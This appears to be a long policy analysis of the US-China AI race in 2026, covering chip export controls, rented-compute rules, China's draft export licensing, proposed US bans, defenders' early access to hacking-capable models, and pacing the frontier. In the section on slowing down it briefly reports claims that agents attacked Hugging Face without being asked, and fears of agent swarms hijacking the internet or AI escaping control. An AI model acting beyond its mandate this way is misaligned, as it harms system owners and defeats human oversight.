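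These conditions limit how many chips China gets but still allow sales that would speed up Chinese training. A seller that shipped a million H200s to American customers could send half a million to China. So far, Beijing's reluctance has limited sales more than the cap has, so there is little evidence from 2026 of how large legal sales would affect the lag.

### The November rule on rented chips

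Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to export advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, a rule it restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But Chinese companies could apparently still rent the same chips in data centres owned by others. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with their training data on hard drives in suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips and planned to fly home with the finished model.

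The rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The data centre's operator also needs a licence if it later starts providing that much to such companies.

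BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts as 16,000 units, and the threshold is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. BIS adds together the chips at separate sites that work as a single system, so operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting them up.

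A limit of 750 H100s is low enough to prevent the training of a new flagship model. Each H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40 per cent of that speed, 750 of them would need roughly two years to do 2 × 10^25 operations. But they would be plenty for fine-tuning an existing model or serving one to customers.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up with forbidden users. American-owned data centres in those countries are exempt if their suppliers report to BIS, which WilmerHale says they must do monthly. Holland & Knight adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too, except in deals that involve only preapproved entities.

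Data centres that already serve Chinese-owned customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. In guidance on 1 December, BIS gave some operators until 17 February 2027 and promised to review their requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). How much the rule delays Chinese models will depend heavily on how many of these licences BIS grants.

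Owners can hide behind other companies, which weakens enforcement just as it weakens Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers. BIS responds by presuming that an exporter knows of a violation if a data centre can't or won't explain who its customers are. That should work fairly well against a large operator that needs a steady supply of new Nvidia servers, but less well against one that already has all the chips it plans to buy.

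Pressure on host governments can help enforce chip controls. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the country started requiring export permits, and China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. The new rule warns of import restrictions and Entity List designations where countries tolerate evasion.

There is also an exception for data centres that use the chips only to recommend products or content, as shopping sites and social media do. The same chips can train a language model, so BIS has to rely on operators' reports and on catching those who switch to training.

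The legal basis for restricting chip rentals is weak in places. BIS claims that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals, because an export "for an entity" in China could include chips sent elsewhere for that entity to use. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as the discovery of a prohibition nobody had noticed. If a court rejected BIS's reading, the bureau would still have the new rule, but its authority over remote access is also disputed.

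### What the chip rules have done to the lag

A rough calculation suggests how much losing rented chips could matter. If a 16-fold disadvantage, or four doublings, accounts for the 13-month lag expected from computing power alone, each halving of China's computing power would add 13 / 4, or about 3.3 months. Without any rented chips, China would have 6.0 million H100-equivalents in 2027 instead of 8.8 million. The added lag would be

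3.3 × log₂(8.8 / 6.0) ≈ 1.8 months.

This treats China's chips as one pool, so it understates the harm to developers that depend on rented chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report of late November, describes Moonshot as particularly exposed because it favours overseas computing providers. According to a person who knows its operations, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to those providers. That person thought the next flagship, Kimi K4, could be delayed until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been trying to rent more computing power in Europe.

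A delay of that length would be visible in the lag on the Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released on 1 September 2026. If nobody published a better open-weight model before Kimi K4 arrived on 1 July 2027, the lag would reach ten months by then. But several Chinese developers are competing to publish a better model, so the lag would grow that long only if all of them were late.

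Z.ai, also called Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion parameters, in November 2026, but has delayed it. One source cited by The Business Times blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and thought the computing rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters.

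This is better evidence about distillation than about chips. GLM-5.5 was behind schedule within a week of the computing rule taking effect, and data centres that already served Chinese customers still had months to get their licences, so the rule probably hasn't caused much of the delay so far. One anonymous person forecast that it might cause delay later.

The longer record seems to weaken the case for chip controls. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The lag didn't grow steadily even though the US repeatedly tightened its controls. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that performance gaps created by export controls are unlikely to last long. It cites DeepSeek, which reportedly worked around the limited bandwidth of Nvidia's H800 chips by dividing the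 work between them more efficiently.

But this record, like the narrowing gap Graylin and Rosenwasser describe, can't show how long the lag would have been without the controls. The H800 is also an odd example of evasion, since Nvidia designed it to comply with the first version of the rules, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes. At most, the record shows that leaky controls didn't widen the lag, which is weak evidence about controls that also cover rented chips.

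Chip controls that fail in the long run can still delay a Chinese model by some months, which is enough for an access restriction. The bigger worry for supporters is that the controls push China to replace American chips sooner. According to ServerNews, Huawei has moved its Ascend 960DT training chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei's chips to improve greatly by 2030 but think the company is unlikely to catch up, because it lacks the best manufacturing equipment. If they are right, it could be several years before Chinese chips make the controls much less useful.

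### Separating chips from distillation

Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models at almost the same time, so either loss could explain a further delay to GLM-5.5. A developer also releases a flagship model only about twice a year, and stockpiled data and existing rental contracts delay the full effect of either loss.

The two causes also interact, because developers that can't copy American models' reasoning need more chips to make up for it. Losing both the reasoning and the chips therefore probably delays them more than the two separate effects added together, so there may be no single correct way to divide the delay between the two causes.

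Model releases over the next year could still help show which restriction is having an effect. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow, told VOA that he expects a reduction in distillation to slow updates to existing models first, because it affects the later stage of training, in which developers refine a model for particular tasks. He expects the limits on rented chips to affect the large training runs behind new flagships. If he is right, weak updates in early 2027 would suggest that developers are held back by the loss of American models' outputs, while good updates without new flagships would suggest a shortage of chips.

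Developers also differ in where their chips are. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If rented chips matter most, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind the other two. If all four slow down equally, distillation is the more likely cause. But four companies are a small sample, and one difficult training run or a batch of faulty Huawei chips could produce the same pattern.

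### Running a model once it is public

Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, to run Kimi K3. Most of that requirement comes from memory. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters. If each is stored at four bits, or half a byte, the weights alone fill at least 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could just about hold the weights. Sixty-four leave room for working memory and let the model answer many users quickly.

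This rules out a private copy for most individuals, schools and small businesses. It also stops a small hospital from running the best open-weight model on site to keep patient data there. A single hacker with a gaming computer can't run it at a useful speed.

A government agency, a large company or a well-funded criminal group could manage this easily. If chips rent for $3 an hour each, 64 cost $192 an hour, or about $4,600 a day. That is a trivial expense for an intelligence service, and a ransomware gang could recover it from one victim. The November rule wouldn't prevent such use, because the only Chinese-owned customer in a foreign data centre could run about 11 such installations there before reaching the threshold.

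Users who can't afford the hardware to run open-weight models depend on hosting companies. The hardware requirement therefore gives governments some control over small users, as long as no host in another country will serve them, but almost none over the users governments worry about most.

The hardware requirement also falls as smaller models improve. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size Z.ai used for GLM-5.4, takes about 375 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and would fit on one server with eight H100s. If a model of that size matches Kimi K3 a few months later, many more people will be able to run a model that capable privately. The hardware requirement adds months to the lag for these people but does not add any for a state.

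### Announcement 48 and the future of Chinese open weights

Beijing could delay the substitute more than any chip rule by keeping new weights from being published. Announcement 48, the draft that China's ministries of commerce and science issued on 16 October 2026, would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
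- the model has at least two trillion parameters
- its capability is among the world's leading, which the draft defines as a place in the global top ten

The core technology includes the weights, unpublished source code, architecture design and methods for speeding up training. ChinaTalk explains that the top-ten test could rank models by overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests they receive. The draft names no ranking body, so officials could probably find a ranking that covers almost any model they wanted to control.

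The parameter test affects flagships most directly. Four Chinese models had passed two trillion parameters by October, including Kimi K3 and two of Alibaba's. GLM-5.5 would too if Z.ai keeps to the planned three trillion. A developer could stay below the limit by making a smaller model, though a good one might still rank in a top ten.

The draft places frontier models under its proposed licences rather than its outright bans, so it doesn't forbid publishing them. The other AI technologies it lists include chip design, memory, training data, hacking abilities and tools that detect AI-generated content.

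For now, companies must register technology exports, including those already under way. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it abroad or comes under foreign control, and China's commerce ministry can add other cases. The inclusion of foreign control follows Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Beijing reversed the deal after a security review.

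Posting weights for anyone to download doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. A developer that publishes under an open licence arguably licenses its technology to every foreigner. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk says may refer to open-weight releases. Companies have to judge for themselves whether to report these releases.

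The licences and bans remain proposals until the ministries publish a final catalogue. The ministries allowed a month for comments, to mid-November, and the registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. The draft hadn't stopped major releases by 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It may even have encouraged them, because the restrictions wouldn't cover technology that is already public, which gave developers with a large model nearly ready a reason to publish it early.

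Beijing has good reasons to keep granting licences, because openness has won Chinese developers foreign users and trust that they would struggle to get with closed models. But openness also costs them money. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so some developers may welcome a reason to keep their best models closed.

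A two-month wait for a licence would add two months to the lag. A general refusal to grant licences would lengthen it far more, because the best Chinese open-weight model would stay at today's level while closed models improved. Foreigners would then have to rely on hosted Chinese models, which Beijing could cut off, or on American open-weight models, unless Washington restricted those too.

### American proposals against Chinese open models

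Part of the American debate is now about restricting the Chinese models themselves. In a joint statement on 24 July, Nvidia, Meta and others asked for something much narrower, action against unauthorised copying. Neither that statement nor the report House committees published in November has legal force, so any restriction would need a new statute or an existing executive power.

The government can most easily stop its own agencies from using Chinese models. It could also forbid American companies to host them, or forbid anyone in the US to download or share them. A ban on downloading or sharing would raise the hardest questions under the First Amendment, which protects publishing and receiving information as well as speaking.

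In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because nobody can read a trillion numbers as they would a program. The government could therefore argue that weights work more like a machine part than a document. Researchers could reply that they publish weights to share their findings and let others check them.

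Moonshot itself would have little protection, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans who host, modify or download its models do have these rights, which cover material from hostile countries. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that required Americans to make a request before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

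The government's best precedent is *TikTok v. Garland*. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the US, largely because China could use it to collect data on Americans. That reasoning applies well to Moonshot's own app but poorly to downloaded weights, because a model running on an American company's server needn't send anything to Moonshot.

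Acting without a new statute would be even harder because sanctions law exempts informational materials. Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok.

A ban that survived in court would still cover only people within American jurisdiction. Moonshot might lose some customers, but someone in Jakarta or Moscow could download the next Kimi model just as soon as they could without the ban. American security teams would lose access to these models, while their attackers could keep using them.

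## What a delay of some months can be used for

The delay that an access restriction gains differs greatly from one user to another. In a simple model, constructed here rather than taken from the literature, it is the shortest of three times:

delay = min(R, S, E)

R is how long the restriction lasts, S is how long an equal open-weight model takes to appear, and E is how long the user needs to get round the restriction. The table applies these to the June order and to a standing ban on foreign use of a new model, assuming the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking.

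| Restriction and user | R | S | E | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order, anyone outside Anthropic | 19 days | 4 to 7 months | Impossible | 19 days |
| Standing ban, a foreign hospital that obeys the law | No end date | 4 to 7 months | Never tries | 4 to 7 months |
| Standing ban, state hackers who know a reseller | No end date | 4 to 7 months | 2 weeks (assumed) | 2 weeks |
| Standing ban, a criminal who needs only what Kimi K2.7 can do | No end date | None | Irrelevant | None |

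Nobody could evade the June order, because Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for everyone, but the order still gained less than three weeks. A standing ban that kept the model running for Americans would last longer but would be much easier to evade. The two weeks in the table are a guess, but the GTG-1002 operators and the resellers' customers all used Claude despite Anthropic's ban on China. So a standing ban would delay law-abiding foreigners the most and hostile states the least.

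The time a ban can gain also shrinks the longer a government waits to impose it. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's release, when nearly all of the lag remained. If it had waited three months, a standing ban could have gained only one to four months.

Restricting access lengthens S only if access was helping rivals catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies closely. The article calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader. It includes distillation, adopting efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, training on the same specialised datasets, reading researchers' blog posts and benefiting from espionage. A ban on hosted models would leave most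 of these channels open, so it could add only part of the extra seven months. If Chinese developers can evade the ban, they keep both the model and the training data that helps them catch up.

### Early access for defenders

A delay protects people only if someone uses it to fix flaws. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. After a month, they had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

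In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. The Firefox comparison is some evidence against his view, though Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. If Schneier is right, defenders have even less time than the model suggests, because attackers could already find the same flaws with models they can download.

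OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak. According to The Hacker News (2026), it launched in May with GPT-5.5 under its usual safeguards, a version for verified defenders, and a more permissive one for people who test systems by attacking them. In August, OpenAI reorganised the vetted access into two tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for specialists.

Vetted access matters because ordinary safeguards block a lot of legitimate security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from the company's own test of advanced hacking requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its safeguards on and 2.0% at the Blue tier, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red tier's specialised model, completed 95.0%. So a researcher who has to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real gets little help from the public version.

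OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, which an attacker could have combined to corrupt the browser's memory and get past one of its internal barriers. Google fixed the more serious one, a compiler flaw, after OpenAI reported it. A few weeks earlier, Kimi K3 had failed to fully exploit even known V8 flaws, so Google probably had its fix before anyone could have found and exploited that flaw with an open-weight model.

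### From a found flaw to an installed fix

Defenders now find flaws much faster than they fix them. Anthropic has used Claude to scan open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and publishes a running count of the flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
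|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

The November figures come almost seven months after Glasswing began, about as long as the longest estimate of the hacking lag. By then, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the reported flaws. Between the two dates, they fixed around 100 a month while Anthropic reported about 650 a month. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported no more. Anthropic also had about 30,000 possible flaws that it hadn't reported, mostly because people have to check them first.

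The backlog is probably less dangerous than its size suggests. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some are false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, examined Anthropic's records about five months into the project in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes while its detailed ledger showed 202, so outsiders should treat the totals as rough.

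Companies that own their code can fix flaws much faster. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for a volunteer. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports far larger numbers. Between March and June, human reviewers marked more than 70,000 findings from OpenAI's tool as fixed, and the company's software automatically marked another half a million as fixed. These figures don't show how many of the flaws were serious, so they aren't comparable to Anthropic's.

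To help volunteer maintainers, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, which pays experts to check reports and prepare fixes before they reach an open-source project. In its first five-day sprint, the program found hundreds of issues and got dozens of fixes accepted. This is a better use of the delay than sending more reports to maintainers, some of whom had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

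Each fix then has to reach the computers that need it. Anthropic warns that its count of fixed flaws doesn't show how widely people have installed the fixes, and neither company has published installation times with these results. Software industry convention gives a rough idea of the normal time, since finders usually give users about 45 days to install a new fix before publishing details of the flaw. Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. Fixing and installation would therefore take about two months in total, well within a lag of four to seven months.

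But both figures are optimistic. Maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, so the two-week average left out the slow cases. And many organisations don't install fixes within 45 days. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread through British hospitals and many other organisations by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched almost two months earlier. Woodward and Rogoyski say the AI-run campaigns observed so far also relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services.

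A fix can put anyone slow to install it at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. An open-weight model can then turn the published fix into an attack, the skill that ExploitBench measures, without having to discover the flaw itself. A delay of some months is therefore enough to deal with any particular flaw that defenders treat as urgent, but much too short to fix every flaw and get the fixes installed everywhere. Measures such as multi-factor authentication, which Anthropic also recommends, may be a better use of the time for a small organisation, since they protect against flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

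### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments plan around this kind of period, which she calls an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee that AI will have some dangerous ability and ends when models with that ability become widely available.

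Toner argues that the best model at any time gets more expensive to train, while matching a given level of ability gets cheaper every year. A policy that targets the frontier, such as a limit on who can build the largest computing clusters, therefore requires monitoring only a few organisations. A policy to keep a fixed ability from spreading, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, requires monitoring more and more people, and becomes more invasive while working less well. She compares it to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

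She accepts that attackers will try to use such abilities and that society isn't ready. She proposes delaying the spread of these abilities a little and using the time to prepare. Governments could train the companies that run power and water systems, get the newest models built into defensive software, and plan for recovery after large attacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), published the year before, similarly treats adaptation as a complement to controlling what AI can do.

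The buffer can be longer than S, because preparation can begin before the dangerous model exists. If evaluators predict an ability three months before a closed model has it, and the lag is four months, defenders have seven months to prepare. Better forecasts can therefore add as much time as a restriction does, without limiting anyone's access. On 2 June, for example, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would probably have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Late in 2026, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese model as capable as Mythos to be some months away, so defenders may have had longer than the average lag in hacking ability suggests.

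In the comments on Toner's essay, one reader asked why society should hurry to adapt when countries might agree to slow AI down, and worried that if adaptation failed, heavy surveillance would have to be introduced in a rush. Another thought it might be impossible to let AI spread openly and then control it strictly later. Both worries are reasonable, and Toner concedes part of the first. She doesn't think adaptation would necessarily be enough if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and isn't confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

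In Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners had strong models, money and months of warning, and still left most of the reported open-source flaws unfixed. This is a practical problem for Toner's alternative, but it doesn't make it worse than an indefinite ban, which would have to keep working for years. How useful a delay is depends on how much the people with the slowest jobs can get done during it.

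A few months would help even less in biology. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. A government could stockpile masks within months if factories had spare capacity, but a universal flu vaccine would take years. Planning is also difficult because no one has a good estimate of how far Chinese open-weight models trail closed US models in biology.

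### Defenders in allied countries

A ban on access for all foreigners also stops defenders in friendly countries from using the delay. When the June order came, the organisations Anthropic was adding to Glasswing included power, water and healthcare companies. Many of the organisations' countries are US allies. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of these organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

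American organisations on Lutnick's list got Mythos 5 back after 14 days, while foreign partners waited until at least 30 June. They could presumably still use the older Mythos Preview, which the order didn't cover. Even so, 19 days without the best tool is 16 per cent of a four-month window or 9 per cent of a seven-month one.

A standing ban on foreign access would last through the whole delay, leaving defenders abroad no head start over attackers. An American power company would have the closed model four to seven months before attackers had an equal one. A German power company would have to wait for the open-weight model, which attackers would get on the same day.

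A country without access to the restricted models would still benefit from many American fixes, because people everywhere use much of the same software. When Mozilla or Google repairs a browser, the fix reaches users in Berlin as soon as those in Boston. But American defenders have little reason of their own to check software that Americans seldom use. One flaw on Anthropic's list, for example, was in DHIS2, a health information system that the University of Oslo coordinates and health ministries in many poorer countries rely on.

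American users depend on foreign maintainers too. The lead developer of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, lives in Sweden. According to Garrity, the developer found that only one of five flaws Mythos reported in curl was a real vulnerability. Only someone who knows the code well can sort such reports, and a nationality ban would stop the developer from using the model that produced them.

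Vetting allied defenders avoids most of this harm. By 22 June, while the order was still in force against Anthropic, OpenAI had set up trusted access for Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union bodies. In October Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access for security professionals and moved Glasswing's members into one of them, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A government that wanted to protect the head start could require this kind of vetting without making citizenship a criterion.

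### Slowing down within the lead

A lead can also give American developers time to make their own models safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which models improve. He worried that AI had started to speed up its own development, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two spent learning how to keep models under control could greatly reduce the danger.

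But Amodei adds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If they slow by more, Chinese projects will pull ahead. The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose American developers lead by L months and work at a fraction r of their full speed, while Chinese developers keep up theirs. The lead shrinks by 1 − r months every month, so it lasts

L / (1 − r) months.

80,000 Hours reports a US lead of six and a half months. Working at half speed would use up that lead in 13 months, and working at three-quarters speed would use it up in 26. Either way, American models would end up six and a half months behind where they would otherwise have been. That delay is much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei wants, so by his own reasoning the US would need a bigger lead or an agreement with China.

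ChinaTalk is more optimistic, because Chinese developers would have less to copy if American ones slowed down. If China would trail by 13 or 14 months without American models to copy, the US could perhaps slow by about that much before losing the lead. ChinaTalk also considers having American companies finish models at the usual rate but release them later. This wouldn't slow the frontier, but it would probably preserve the lead, since Chinese developers would wait longer for new models to learn from. Vetted defenders could also use the extra months. Some safety measures might barely reduce the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that their effect on the race is too small to matter, because the American advantage in computing power is so large.

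When people in Washington told Zilan Qian that the US needed to get further ahead before it could slow down comfortably, she asked how far, and none had a clear answer. She concludes that in practice the answer is "the larger, the better". Amodei also wants the lead to be as large as possible. A country with that aim can always put off slowing down, and Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

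She thinks fear drives this more than evidence does. People who see that China is behind on tests worry about its engineers, electricity or data instead. She argues that none of these would change much during a slowdown. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, for example, 87 were still at one in 2025. Cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips, but it can't make up for China's lack of advanced ones.

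Anthropic's own figures offer a possible answer to her question. The company hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would closely match Amodei's extra year or two. But Anthropic presents such a lead as a good outcome and does not commit to slowing down if it gets one. Qian's objection therefore still applies, because unless someone names a sufficient lead in advance, supporters of restrictions can treat any lead as too small to justify slowing down. Toner described the same vagueness about chip controls, telling Wiblin, an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, that there was very little agreement on their goal.

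Naming a number would also require a way to measure the lead. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier that Amodei wants to pace. Estimates of the lag in 2026 ran from about two months to eight, depending largely on the tests used. These estimates compare released models, but pacing depends on the best models each side has built, including any that Chinese developers have not released. A developer that tried to use up all but the last month of its lead could easily fall behind by accident.

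The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that Amodei wants to slow down and widen the lead at the same time. It cites a preprint that models a two-player race in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to overtake. In that model, the sprint ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't change that. This is a good reason to share evidence of danger with Beijing but a weaker one to drop chip controls, because a laggard still can't sprint without enough chips.

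The US government may not want to use any of the lead to proceed more cautiously. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed slowing down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". In that case, access restrictions would allow time for a slowdown that nobody intended to carry out.

### Military and intelligence advantage

Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO predicts a bipolar world with China holding the competitive advantage* quotes Amodei as saying that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because the leader could use its AI to develop still better systems. He also warns that if China led, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

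If having a lead helped companies extend it in this way, Chinese models should have fallen further behind as American companies relied more on AI to write their software. The lag has shown no clear trend since 2024, which is evidence against the claim for the models built so far. But Amodei dates the sharp acceleration only to the summer of 2026, which is too recent for the lag to be conclusive evidence.

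Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, calls Amodei's military argument "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks in *The Race to What?* (2026) which ability the leader has, whether it works outside tests, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will disappear with the next release. Even with a better model, someone still has to source the minerals for drones, run the factories and train the units. China is strong in manufacturing, so it might get more military use out of a model six months behind than the US gets out of a newer one.

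Hacking is a better candidate, because an attacker needs only software and computers. Bauschard agrees that an attack the other side couldn't detect or recover from would be a serious strategic advantage. Anthropic's claim that governments can deploy new military capabilities within weeks is plausible for a hacking tool, but much less plausible for a new aircraft. Espionage can also turn a temporary lead into a lasting gain, since an intelligence service that copies a weapon design in March still has it in September, when everyone else can download a model as good as the one it used. GTG-1002 shows that a state will use AI this way, but its few successful intrusions don't show that AI gave China a lasting advantage, and governments would probably keep the best evidence secret.

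A large lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or attack the American AI effort if it thought US companies were close to a decisive breakthrough. Scholars disagree about how speed affects this risk. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before such a breakthrough is dangerous, so getting through it faster could make miscalculation less likely. Miles Brundage argues that racing leads developers to cut corners and could end in accidents or war.

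Even if a lead of months is decisive for armed forces, restricting access to hosted models does little to secure it. A military or intelligence service can afford to run Kimi K3 privately and has the skill to get false accounts, so E may be only days for such a user. Chip controls, and security that keeps spies from stealing the weights, address military competition much more directly.

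## How foreign customers and governments respond

By one count, Chinese models already had most of the traffic on the best-known public measure in February 2026, more than three months before Commerce restricted Fable 5 in June. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreigners learned from the order not to depend on American AI and moved towards Chinese models as a result. Foreign leaders did complain about the order, and rival companies used it in their advertising.

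### Reactions in June

The G7 leaders met in France a few days after the order. National Law Review reports that President Macron, at a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that if the US "from one day to the next can turn off the switch," it would harm both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it. AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) adds that Macron welcomed American officials' recognition that such models could be dangerous, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

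India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued that democracies need free access to frontier AI to protect their critical infrastructure, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal. Participants at the summit also discussed a network of "trusted partners", friendly governments and companies that would keep their access to American models during any future restriction. It was unclear whether this would help an ordinary start-up that lost a model overnight. Modi and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, both asked for more American AI, and Macron's fallback was French AI rather than Chinese.

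Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order. Sakana, a leading Japanese AI company, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, said the restrictions confirmed the danger of depending on a few technology giants. Z.ai, Sakana and Cohere compete with Anthropic, so their responses are better evidence of what they thought would sell than of what customers did.

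Clear cases of customers who left because of the order are harder to find. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) mentions a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, but it did so to save several million dollars.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

Most claims about switching to Chinese models rely on data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one account. It publishes how many tokens each model processes. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. National Law Review also gives 61%, for mid-2026.

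*Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) had already reported the same number on 25 February. The later articles may be repeating it, in which case they can't show whether the share changed in June.

| Date | What the figure covers | Share of tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Chinese open-weight models | Under 2% | Graylin and Rosenwasser |
| January 2025 | Closed models from four US companies | 64% | Taboga |
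| January 2026 | Closed models from four US companies | 62% | Taboga |
| February 2026 | Chinese models | 61% | Gülen |
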